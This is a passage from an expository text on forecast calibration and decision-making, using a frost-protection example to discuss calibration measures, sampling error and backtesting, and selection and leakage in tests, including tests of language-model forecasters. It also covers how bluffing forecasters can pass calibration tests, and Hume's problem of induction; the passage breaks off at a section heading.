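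The two bounds are far apart when the error is small, and Gopalan and Hu show with two examples that neither can be improved much. In the first, the forecast is always 1/2 and the true frequency of frost is 1/2 + *e*. The user guesses whether frost will come and receives 1 for a correct guess. Both guesses look equally good at a forecast of 1/2, so the user might always guess "no frost". That guess is right with probability 1/2 − *e*, while "frost" would be right with probability 1/2 + *e*. The loss is 2*e*, twice the ECE. If *e* is 0.05, the user is right on 45 percent of nights instead of a possible 55 percent.

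In the second example, forecasts are spread evenly between *e* and 1, and each is too high by *e*. The ECE is again *e*, but the CDL is at most *e*²/(1 − *e*), which is about 0.0026 when *e* is 0.05, nearly forty times smaller than in the first example. An error does harm only if the forecast and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of the user's threshold. That happens every night in the first example but only about one night in twenty in the second, and on those nights the decision was close anyway.

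A small expected calibration error (ECE) is reassuring for any user because it limits the loss from acting on the forecasts. Whether a large ECE matters depends on where the errors are relative to the user's threshold for acting. A grower with a threshold of 0.2 should worry most about errors in forecasts near 0.2.

### Measures that can be tested and acted on

Nobody can estimate CDL from a record when forecasts vary continuously. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite record, every forecast value occurs once. With hindsight, someone could write a rule that assigns the right answer to each value, such as "frost" to 0.4127 and "no frost" to 0.4131. The best response to the forecasts does worse than that rule on the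 record, so the measured CDL is at least 1/9 however long the record is, even though the true CDL is zero.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, name the two properties that a user wants in a calibration measure. A measure is actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions, and testable if people can estimate it from a finite record. ECE is actionable but, in many practical cases, not testable. Their own measure, cutoff calibration error, uses ranges of forecasts instead of single values. The error for a range is the sum of outcome minus forecast over the nights in that range, divided by the number of nights in the whole record. Cutoff calibration error is the largest of these errors, ignoring sign, over all possible ranges.

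A low cutoff error guarantees that the best response does nearly as well as any rule in which a higher forecast never leads to less protection. Those rules include most sensible corrections, but not the one a grower would need if frost were less common on the nights when the model gave it a higher chance. Gopalan and colleagues found that the comparison can also include rules that switch between actions a limited number of times as the forecast rises. It can't include every correction that changes smoothly with the forecast, because no finite record would be enough to test the model against all of them.

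Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the rules in the comparison but have the user round the forecast to a grid, such as tenths or hundredths, and then take the best response to the rounded figure. Because many nights now share each value, a rule chosen in hindsight can no longer treat each night separately. The grid spacing in their measure is set to balance rounding error against the measured miscalibration. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the measure is α, a user who rounds to that grid loses at most 4α compared with the best rule. In their experiments, the measure could be estimated more reliably than the alternatives in most settings. It also continued to track users' losses when the best correction was not monotone, while cutoff error did not. Chatterjee and Barber state that their ranking-based measure is also testable and actionable.

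*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that passing a few tests tied to the user's own choices can be enough to justify acting on a forecast as if it were true, so the user may not need every forecast value to be right.

### Information the model lacks

Hullman points out that the theorem assumes the user has no information beyond the forecast, and that put this way it "can seem to border on tautological". People who give forecasts to experts usually hope the experts know something more. If they wanted the doctor or the grower to follow the model every time, they could automate the decision.

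Suppose the grower owns a hygrometer and the model doesn't use humidity. In the last section, frost came on 6 of the 20 dry nights with a forecast of 0.1 and on only 2 of the 60 moist ones. A grower who also heats on those dry nights spends another 20,000 on fuel and saves fruit worth 30,000, so the total cost falls from 60,000 to 50,000. The model is still calibrated, and no rule that uses only the forecast beats the best response to it, but the grower has no reason to use only the forecast.

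That improvement requires a record of how often frost followed each combination of forecast and humidity. Without one, the grower has to guess how to combine the two, and the natural guess can be wrong. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) considers a user who has her own confidence as well as the model's. It proves that even if the model is perfectly calibrated, every policy that makes her more likely to act as either confidence rises may be worse than the best policy.

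In the odd record from the last section, Ben forecasts a 0.5 chance of frost on calm nights and 0.3 on windy ones. The grower can see for herself whether the sky is clear, and clear nights have more frost overall.

| | Calm (Ben gives 0.5) | Windy (Ben gives 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cloudy | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On cloudy nights the grower should heat when Ben's forecast is 0.3 and leave the heaters off when it is 0.5. Without the table, the grower would have no reason to do this. The best policy costs 30,000 over the 40 nights. Among policies where a clearer sky or a higher forecast never counts against heating, the cheapest costs 40,000, the same as heating every night. Ben's forecasts are calibrated, and so is the grower's own estimate from the clouds.

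Weather like this is surely rare, and the result shows only that such cases are possible, not how often experts do worse by using what they know. Hullman treats whether experts have useful extra information as a separate question. When they don't, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the remaining problem is to help them see that following the model is in their own interest. So the grower who wants to overrule the forecast on dry nights should first check the record of past dry nights. If that record is too short, there is no general answer to how much weight the hygrometer deserves.

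### Costs that move with the errors

In the theorem, the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome, but a frost during full bloom may cost far more than one a month earlier. Suppose the 80 nights with a forecast of 0.1 divide as follows.

| Nights with a forecast of 0.1 | Nights | Frosts | Loss per frost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before bloom | 40 | 7 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| In bloom | 40 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.05 |

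The forecasts are calibrated over the 80 nights. A grower who updates the threshold but treats the forecast as the true chance of frost correctly leaves the heaters off before bloom, but heats on all 40 nights in bloom. The heating costs 40,000 and prevents one frost that would have cost 20,000.

Ignoring the stage of the crop doesn't help. The loss a frost would cause, averaged over the 80 nights, is 12,500, which gives a threshold of 0.08. The grower would then spend 80,000 heating on all 80 nights, when never heating would have cost 55,000. The average is misleading because most of the frosts came when they did less damage. The remedy is to check calibration separately for each stage of the crop, as multicalibration does for groups. The theorem applies within each stage if the forecast is calibrated there.

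The theorem also assumes that acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome, which is reasonable for heaters and frost but not in every case.

### Bets with someone who can choose

A user can also lose money on calibrated forecasts if somebody else chooses which ones the user bets on. Suppose that on every night with a forecast of 0.1, the grower offers a neighbour a ticket that costs 120 and pays 1,000 if frost comes. Taking the forecast at face value, the grower values the ticket at 100 and expects to make 20 on each sale. If the neighbour buys on all 80 nights, the grower takes in 9,600, pays out 8,000 and makes 1,600.

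But if the neighbour has the hygrometer and buys only on the 20 dry nights, the grower takes in 2,400 and pays out 6,000. The forecasts are still as calibrated overall, but not on the nights when the neighbour wants to bet, which are the only nights that affect the grower's money. The neighbour's wish to buy is information about frost, so even a grower who can't see the hygrometer should check how often frost has come on nights when the neighbour wanted a ticket.

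The same thing can happen whenever another party chooses the cases. An insurer whose model is calibrated for the whole population may lose money if most of its customers know they are at high risk.

### The optimizer's curse

The grower can do this kind of selecting on her own. Suppose she is choosing between three new heating systems, each of which would in fact save 10,000 a year. She tests each one and gets an estimate that is right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000. She then buys the system with the highest estimate, which probably had a lucky test. On average, its estimate will be about 11,700, or 1,700 more than the system will save.

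Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When all the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the highest error, so the expected disappointment is the average value of that error. It is about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. A single estimate is too high half of the time, but the highest of three is too high unless all three errors are negative, so it is too high seven times in eight.

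The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better, since luck then has less influence on the choice, but it doesn't disappear quickly. Smith and Winkler first reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54, after a reader found an error in the simulation. In that case the person choosing picks the best option 73 percent of the time, so the choice is usually fine and the main harm is to the budget.

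It may seem odd that estimates which are right on average can mislead on average. The explanation is that "right on average" can mean two things. An estimate is unbiased if, for a given true value, the estimates average out to that value:

E[estimate | true value] = true value.

It is calibrated, given all the evidence, if the true values average out to the estimate among cases with the same evidence:

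E[true value | all the evidence] = estimate.

The grower chooses by looking at the estimates, so the evidence determines her choice. If the estimates are calibrated given that evidence, the expected true value of whichever system she picks equals its estimate, and her expected disappointment is zero. Unbiasedness doesn't guarantee this, because it describes how estimates behave on average when the true value is fixed, while the grower has fixed estimates and is uncertain about the true values.

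To turn unbiased estimates into calibrated ones, she needs to know how much heating systems typically save and how much their savings vary. Suppose their true savings average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the same as the test error. Then about half of an estimate's difference from 10,000 is luck, on average, so she should lower an estimate of 13,000 to 11,500. If she tests ten such systems, the highest raw estimate will average about 14,350, but the true savings of that system will average about 12,180, as will its adjusted estimate. She still buys the same system, because the adjustment doesn't change the ranking when all the tests are equally noisy. If some tests are noisier than others, their estimates move further towards 10,000, and her choice may change.

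This is the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, notes that a paper on decision trees published a year after theirs used a similar analysis. How well the remedy works depends on the assumption about what is typical. If most systems really save 6,000, the adjusted estimates will still be too high.

Using all the evidence also matters. Suppose the three systems are the same machine under different labels, so they all save the same unknown amount. If the grower adjusted each estimate using only that system's own test, each adjusted estimate would be calibrated on its own, but the highest of the three would still be too high on average, by about 850. This is because she would be ignoring the other two tests, which are also evidence about the system with the highest estimate.

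The curse can affect the nightly decision in the same way. Suppose the true chance of frost is 0.25 every night, and a model forecasts 0.15 on a random half of the nights and 0.35 on the rest. The forecasts are unbiased because they average 0.25. A grower with a threshold of 0.2 heats only on the nights with a forecast of 0.35. She expects to lose an average of 750 on each unheated night, but the actual average is 1,250. Heating and frost damage together cost her an average of 1,125 a night, more than the 1,000 she would have paid by heating every night. She could detect the problem from a record of outcomes, because frost would follow a quarter of the forecasts of 0.15. She could then read both forecasts as 0.25 and heat every night.

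## How much a record of past predictions proves

So far we have treated the shares in the grower's record as long-run frequencies, but a real record covers only a limited number of nights. Frost followed 8 of the 80 forecasts of 0.1, but with the same model it might by chance have followed 5 or 13. The record therefore gives only an estimate of the long-run frequency.

### Eight frosts in eighty nights

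Suppose the true rate of frost after forecasts of 0.1 is 20 percent, the rate at which heating starts to pay. Eighty independent nights would then bring eight or fewer frosts only about 1.3 percent of the time, so eight frosts are fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Statisticians usually summarise such evidence with a 95 percent confidence interval, which excludes any rate at which a count this low, or a count this high, would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time.

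| Nights | Frosts | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.1, all 80 | 8 | 4 to 19 percent |
| Forecast of 0.1, first 40 | 4 | 3 to 24 percent |
| Forecast of 0.1, 20 with dry air | 6 | 12 to 54 percent |
| Forecast of 0.7, all 20 | 14 | 46 to 88 percent |

The interval for forecasts of 0.1 ends just below the threshold of 0.2, so the grower can leave the heaters off on those nights with some confidence. She couldn't have done so with the same confidence halfway through the record. The interval for forecasts of 0.7 is very wide, but all of it is far above 0.2, so she should heat on those nights even if the forecast is fairly inaccurate.

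The case for heating on dry nights is less clear. In the last section, it paid to heat on those nights because frost came on 6 of the 20. But a true frost rate of 12 percent could also have produced that record, and at that rate the extra fuel would be wasted. If the grower noticed the pattern only after sorting her nights in several ways, it is even more likely to be due to chance.

Adding more nights narrows the interval slowly, since halving its width takes about four times as many. Extra nights also help less when they aren't independent. If the weather came in four-night spells and every night in a spell had the same outcome, 80 nights would provide only as much evidence as 20 independent nights. Two frosts in 20 nights are consistent with any rate from 1 to 32 percent.

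The "95 percent" describes the method. If intervals were computed this way from many records, at least 95 percent of them would contain the true rate. Grote and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind hold only before anyone draws the sample. The 80 nights the grower ends up with may be unrepresentative, and she could not tell that from the calculation.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

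A record with no failures is easy to overrate. If failures happen independently at rate *q*, the chance of none in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So at 95 percent confidence, a record of *n* cases with no failures is consistent with any failure rate up to about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent at that confidence takes about 300 cases if none fail and about 475 if one does.

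This matters for real orchardists, whose thresholds can be as low as 0.02. The forecasts that save such a grower money, by letting the heaters stay off, take the longest to check. The grower would leave the heaters off only if the model gave a chance of frost of, say, 0.01, and would need about 150 such nights without a frost to be confident that the true rate was below 0.02. Even if 0.01 were exactly right, all 150 nights would be free of frost only 22 percent of the time.

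People can also deliberately build a good record that hides the risk of rare failures. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that a fund manager can use derivatives to shift risk into rare, large losses and look good for long periods. A fund with a 5 percent chance of collapse each year has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years, and ten years without a collapse only rule out annual rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

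### How banks test their loss limits

Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, and supervisors judge those models by their record. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 percent of days. Under international standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, supervisors count how often losses exceed the estimate over 250 trading days. Up to four breaches put the model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone.

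A correct model should have 2.5 breaches on average. If the days are independent, the chances of each result are as follows.

| True coverage of the limit | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent, as claimed | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98 percent | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97 percent | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

Supervisors flag a correct model about one year in nine. A model with 98 percent coverage, whose limit is breached twice as often as it should be, stays in the green zone 44 percent of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one error but increase the other, so reducing both requires more data. If supervisors used 1,000 days of data and flagged models with 15 or more breaches, a correct model would be flagged about 8 percent of the time and the model with 98 percent coverage would pass about 10 percent of the time. But collecting that much data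 takes four years, during which the bank's positions and markets may have changed.

The Committee's current framework keeps the three zones and uses them to set capital. The multiplier on the model's figure is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.7 at five breaches to 1.92 at nine, and is 2 in the red. This seems sensible when the evidence is weak, since a result that a correct model often produces brings only a small penalty. The framework also tests single trading desks, which lose permission to use the model after more than 12 breaches of the 99 percent limit in a year or more than 30 of a 97.5 percent limit. The allowance of 12 is lenient, since a desk that breaches its 99 percent limit four times as often as it should would still pass that test about four years in five.

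### Records that look better than they are

These calculations assume that someone chose the model before looking at its record. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, on average one of them will get all ten right, and about eleven will get at least nine. Someone who got all ten right still has a one-half chance of guessing the next flip. A swindler can arrange such a record by sending each of 1,024 growers a different sequence of ten yes-or-no frost forecasts. One grower will receive ten correct forecasts and may well pay for the eleventh.

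The optimizer's curse from the last section is a milder form of the same effect. The simplest protection is a fresh test. A winner who was only guessing has one chance in 1,024 of calling another ten flips correctly. Without a fresh test, the record has to be longer. Suppose the grower tries 100 models and keeps one that has never failed. If she wants at most a 5 percent chance that any model with a 1 percent failure rate gets through, she needs about 760 cases without a failure, instead of the 300 she would need for a single model.

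Choosing between models uses up test data in the same way. The guarantee from the first section requires test cases that nobody looked at while choosing the model, so Grote and colleagues conclude that a test set can be used only once. Developers therefore need more data, because they can't use the same cases to find a good model and to measure how good it is. A developer who tests, adjusts and tests again on the same nights is gradually fitting the model to those nights, even if no single step looks like cheating.

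Answers can also leak into the test, which is a serious problem in backtests of language models because they have read large parts of the internet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. A search tool restricted to pages from before a certain date may still return pages updated later. The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a tester today uses only questions that already have answers, and one of them is whether a record frost will hit the valley before 2040. The answer has to be yes, because nobody could know before 2040 that it was no. A model can work this out from how the questions were chosen, without knowing anything about frost.

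Live tests avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of AI forecasters that works this way. The results of a live test take time to arrive, and they can seem to show more than they do when there are many questions. A hundred questions that all depend on who wins one election are closer to a single case than to a hundred, and a reckless forecaster who guesses the winner will do very well on all of them.

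### Predicting and fitting

Philosophers disagree about whether data support a hypothesis more when the hypothesis predicted them than when it was built to fit the data. The hypothesis and the data may be the same in both cases, so it isn't obvious why the order should matter.

Patrick Maher (1988) gave an example in which predicting results clearly seems to count for more than fitting a list to results already known. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before any coin is tossed, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would believe only the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss. Maher's explanation is that her success is evidence that she has a reliable method of predicting the coin, while the first person's list is not. The strength of that evidence depends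 on how many people tried. If 2⁹⁹ people had guessed, one of them would probably get the first 99 right by luck, and her prediction for the hundredth would be no better than chance.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, traced the difference between prediction and accommodation to how people fit models. A formula with ten adjustable numbers can match ten nights of temperatures exactly, including the thermometer's errors, and then be wildly wrong about the eleventh. This is called overfitting. A modeller who fits some of the data and correctly predicts the rest has probably avoided it, but if she fits all the data, an outsider can't tell whether she has.

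Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, illustrates how much harder it is to predict a new result than to fit past ones. A student weighs a dumbbell eight times on a scale that reads to a tenth of a pound and gets 3.0 each time. She can draw any number of curves through those eight points, but for every curve that also gives 3.0 for the ninth weighing, about 99 give something else. Grote and colleagues make the same point about deep neural networks, which can fit pure noise very well in training and then fail completely on new cases.

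Hitchcock and Sober accept that the overfitting argument has limits. Under this argument, prediction is valuable as evidence of how the modeller worked, and that evidence is unnecessary if the work can be inspected directly. For example, the FAO's frost formula has only two fitted numbers, so a grower who fits it to 200 nights can tell, without waiting another season, that there is little room for overfitting. A model fitted to all the data may even be better, because it is based on more evidence.

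A model can be tested on old data as long as the answers couldn't have influenced the choice of model. Huegerich allows tests on old data that wasn't used to develop the method, and considers an objection that Forster and Sober raised in 1994. Someone could offer one particular wiggly curve that passes through every known point and call it a method. It would then "predict" any point that a tester held back. Huegerich replies that nobody could have chosen that curve without knowing the answers, so this is also leakage.

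He also argues that more successes matter only because they rule out rival methods that have done equally well. For probabilities, this is closer to ordinary statistics than it sounds. A forecast of 0.1 always has rivals such as 0.08 and 0.15, and only data from more nights can distinguish them.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecasting record might prove very little if the forecaster was trying to pass the test, even if the record is long, nobody selected it and no answers leaked.

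A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass a test of long-run calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the mathematical rules and who updates them accordingly, also expects to pass. He thought this was awkward for the theory of coherence, because such a person is sure he will be calibrated in the long run however poor his assumptions are.

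If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the weather can make every forecast wrong by at least 0.5. The opponent sends frost when the forecast is below 0.5 and withholds it otherwise. In Oakes's (1985) version, frost remains a matter of chance, but the opponent makes that chance differ from the forecast. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* shows that a forecaster can counter such an opponent by choosing forecasts partly at random, as the last section mentioned.

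Foster and Hart, in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, derive this and related results from the single idea of choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve. A simple procedure in that spirit keeps a running total, for each forecast value, of actual frosts minus the number forecast. Suppose the forecaster has seen two more frosts than forecast on nights when she said 0.3, and three fewer on nights when she said 0.4. The sum of the squared totals is 4 + 9 = 13. Tonight she chooses at random, forecasting 0.3 with probability 3/5 and 0.4 with probability 2/5.

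| Tonight's forecast | New sum if frost comes | New sum if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 16.29 | 11.89 |
| Always 0.4 | 9.76 | 15.56 |
| 0.3 or 0.4 at random (expected sum) | 13.68 | 13.36 |

If she announced either value for certain, the opponent could choose the weather that made her errors much worse. When she randomises between them, frost makes one total worse and the other better, and no frost does the reverse. Her probabilities make the two effects nearly cancel in either case. The opponent may know her method and her whole record, but not tonight's random draw. She can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring values, or a single value with no error, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low. The sum grows so slowly that her error per night shrinks to about the spacing between forecast values, even though she never looks at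 the sky.

Foster and Vohra also give a more general proof, which treats the season as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. Forecasts must be multiples of 1/*k*, and the forecaster's loss is the miscalibration term of the Brier score. Suppose the opponent must reveal his plan in advance, including the odds of any dice he will roll. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of frost each night and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over many nights, the frequencies of frost will be within about 1/*k* of her forecasts, so her loss will be small. Because she has a good reply to every plan she might be shown, the minimax theorem implies that she also has a single randomised strategy that keeps her equally well calibrated in any weather, without seeing the plan.

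Calibration means that a forecaster's past predictions agree with the outcomes overall. Foster and Vohra contrast this with "merging", a stronger property that also guarantees that the forecasts will agree with future outcomes. Ordinary calibration, however good, does not imply merging.

### Harder tests

A stricter test can expose some forecasters who are calibrated overall, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass it. Suppose two nights without frost always alternate with two nights of frost. A forecaster who gives frost a probability of 0.5 every night is calibrated overall, and also on odd nights and even nights taken separately. Checking the nights that follow two nights without frost would expose her, because frost always comes on those nights. A tester could list many such checks, but Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable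 list of them, including one that contains every check a computer program could carry out.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in the same year that the problem isn't specific to calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of nights, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes it at least 95 percent of the time whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows nothing can use a randomised strategy to pass at least 95 percent of the time in any weather. The proof uses the same game. The forecaster could pass against any plan the opponent revealed by forecasting honestly from it, so there is a strategy that passes against every plan.

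Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, gives a simple example. The tester writes down her own probability for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten nights, and the forecaster passes if he gave the actual sequence a higher probability than she did. The bluffer picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and spreads the tester's probability for it over the others. He now gives the other 1,023 slightly more probability than she did, so he fails only if the one he ruled out occurs, which has a one in 1,024 chance whatever the weather does.

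Later work ruled out several possible fixes. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni proved that under any test that accepts true forecasters, a bluffer can avoid exposure for any number of periods he chooses in advance. With unlimited data, there are tests under which every bluffing strategy fails in some possible weather. But for any probabilities assigned to the possible weather, a bluffer has a strategy that is likely to pass except in weather that those probabilities make very unlikely. Keeping the test secret doesn't obviously help, because the bluffer can prepare for a mixture of possible tests, and Foster and Vohra note that a mixture of good tests is itself a good test. In *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008), Eran Shmaya proved that even infinite data isn't enough if the tester sees only the forecasts actually made, and not what the forecaster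 would have said in other weather. His proof applies to all "Borel" tests, which include practically any rule a tester could write down.

These theorems show that the strategies exist but not how to construct them in practice, as Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) acknowledge in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*. Constructing them can be extremely hard. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, due to Fortnow and Vohra, in which the sequence of outcomes may encode a large number followed by its factors. A bluffer could be sure of passing only if he could factor such numbers, and much of modern cryptography rests on the belief that nobody can do that efficiently. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Easy tricks are a more immediate worry, and calibration is vulnerable to one.

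### What a bluffer can't guarantee

A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee calibration but not resolution. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging experts by the Brier score. If frost is a fair coin toss every night, no forecaster can reliably bring the long-run score below 0.25. If the weather has patterns, a forecaster who recognises them can score lower, but no strategy guarantees a lower score without knowledge of those patterns.

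Brier scores are good for comparing forecasters, but a tester can't use them to certify a single forecaster without knowing which score is good enough. Foster and Vohra point out that this would require knowing in advance how predictable the weather was.

A tester might compare forecasters with each other. Feinberg and Stewart designed a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the others give. If one forecaster knows the truth, a bluffer can no longer be sure of passing, because he can't predict how her forecasts will group the events. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that a simple comparison of likelihoods can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one within a fixed time. But both approaches need at least one informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if nobody knows the truth, several bluffers working independently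 can all pass a comparative test designed to pick out someone who does.

Another reply is to assume something about the weather, such as that nights are independent and the chance of frost never changes. Suppose everyone accepts this, but nobody knows what the chance is. We can then ask an expert to name it at the start. A bluffer who picks a number at random between 0 and 1 has at best about a one in ten chance of being within 0.05 of the truth, and 400 nights of results will be enough to rule out most guesses that are further off.

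It matters that the assumption doesn't let the bluffer hedge. Exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the nights doesn't affect their joint probability, sounds similar, but it lets a forecaster say that the chance of frost is unknown and learn it along the way. Sandroni and Shmaya show that under exchangeability, a bluffer can still pass any test that accepts true forecasters if the record is finite. With an infinite record, there is a test he can't be sure of passing.

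An outsider could spread her belief over all the processes that the assumption allows and forecast with the average. Pomatto found the general condition: a test that works exists only if some such average is very different from every allowed process. The first assumption meets this condition because an average of several constant frost rates isn't itself a constant rate, but the second doesn't because an average of exchangeable processes is exchangeable. When a test is possible, a good one is to check whether the expert gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than this outsider did.

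Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, accepts a test that fails some true experts. His tester starts with her own beliefs about the weather and updates them every night. A forecaster passes if he ends up giving the outcomes a higher probability than she does and his forecasts don't converge on hers too quickly. Judged by the tester's beliefs, a bluffer fails with probability one. True experts fail only when the tester quickly learns the true probabilities herself, in which case she hardly needs an expert. This seems the most practical of the replies, since most people who consult a forecaster already have some idea of what to expect. A grower could start with the valley's climate records and check whether the model forecasts better than those records alone.

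### Taking a forecaster's skill and leaving the errors

Foster and Hart also asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated without discarding what she knows. The procedures above guarantee a well-calibrated record, but an expert who followed one would ignore her own knowledge of the weather.

Their solution, "calibeating", is to replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. The copyist says 0.3 when frost follows a tenth of the time. After 30 such nights with three frosts, the grower would read the copyist's next 0.3 as 0.1. She no longer needs a finished record to make this correction, because each night she uses only what she knows at the time. Foster and Hart prove that, over a long record, this lowers the Brier score by at least the miscalibration term. For the copyist, the score would fall from 0.154 towards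 the model's 0.114. The guarantee holds even if an opponent picks both the weather and the original forecasts, and even if the frequencies never stabilize. As before, the correction can't improve the forecaster who always says 0.22, because she puts every night in one group.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) checked whether these results depend on the Brier score. They considered all bounded scores that are "proper", meaning that the true probability is the best forecast to give. Calibration carries over to all of these scores, but calibeating doesn't, because changing the score can change which of two calibrated forecasters ranks higher.

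| | Forecasts | Resolution | Cost per night, threshold 0.2 | Cost per night, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.1 on half the nights, 0.5 on half | 0.0400 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forecaster B | 0.25 on 90 percent, 0.75 on 10 percent | 0.0225 | 1,000 | 1,425 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but A has the better Brier score and serves the grower better at the usual costs. If heating cost 3,000 a night, however, the threshold for heating would be 0.6. A would then never recommend heating, and B would be the better choice. A ranking by one score is therefore only a rough guide to which forecaster a particular user should follow. Foster and Hart extend the simple replacement method to every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast.

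They prove that being calibrated under all these scores is equivalent to the "no regrets" guarantee from the last section. So the guarantee also covers a bluffer's calibrated forecasts, even though those forecasts may be useless to the grower.

### Honest models and strategic forecasters

The Foster–Vohra result probably shouldn't worry the grower much if her model is a fixed procedure that turns evening readings into a forecast. The bluffer's strategy needs a running record of its own errors, and a fixed model doesn't use one. If such a model is calibrated over several hundred nights that its makers hadn't seen, that is real evidence about the model, subject to the sampling error and selection described above. The result is more worrying when the forecaster can see the score and adjust. A firm that revises its forecasts every night based on its published calibration record could stay well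 calibrated while using very little meteorology.

An expert who knows the true probabilities can also pass a calibration test while withholding some of what she knows. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet study such an expert who wants to influence what the user does. They show that, for a natural class of processes, she can pass the test with any pattern of forecasts that is no more informative than her honest ones, so her forecasts must be accurate on average but can be as vague as she likes.

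Suppose the firm behind the grower's model also sells heating fuel. Honest frost forecasts of 0.1 on 80 nights and 0.7 on 20 would lead the grower to heat on only those 20 nights. If the firm instead announces the base rate of 0.22 every night, she heats on all 100, and her total cost rises from 60,000 to 100,000. The firm's forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, so an audit of how often frost followed them would find nothing wrong. Comparing the firm's Brier score of 0.1716 with a rival forecaster's better score of 0.114 would expose the problem.

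## Why past success does not guarantee future success

Suppose the grower's model is a fixed procedure, its record covers thousands of nights, and nobody selected the record or tried to game the test. She can then be nearly certain that the model has been calibrated so far. To act on tonight's forecast, she also has to assume that it will stay calibrated. The urn example in the first section includes this assumption, because the urn's contents never change, but she needs a reason to think her forecasts are similarly stable.

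### Hume's argument

David Hume argued in 1748 that she has none. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, divides the objects of reasoning into "Relations of Ideas", such as the truths of geometry, and "Matters of Fact". Applied to the frost model, his argument goes like this:

1. The record covers only past nights. That the model will be calibrated on future nights is a further claim.
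2. To get from the record to that claim, the grower has to assume that future nights will resemble past ones in the ways that matter to the model.
3. She could support this assumption only by logic and mathematics or by reasoning from experience.
4. Logic and mathematics can't establish it, because there is no contradiction in a model being calibrated for a thousand nights and badly wrong ever after.
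5. Experience can't establish it without circularity. She might point out that models with good records have usually stayed good. But that is also a record of the past, and applying it to next spring requires the same assumption.
6. So she has no good argument that the model will stay calibrated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* treats steps 4 and 5 as the two horns of a dilemma. It quotes Bertrand Russell's view that, if the problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

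Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that the argument can also apply when the grower needs only a good chance, rather than certainty, that the model will stay calibrated. There is also no contradiction in supposing that a model with a good record is unlikely to stay good. (Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself meant to include probabilities.) The confidence intervals in the last section don't help either, because they all assumed independent nights with a constant frost rate, which is the assumption in step 2 in mathematical form.

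Hume's argument applies as much to the heaters, which have always worked so far, and to the neighbour's advice as it does to the model. So it gives the grower no reason to trust the model less than anything else she relies on, and it doesn't show that the model has a serious chance of failing.

### Two rules with the same record

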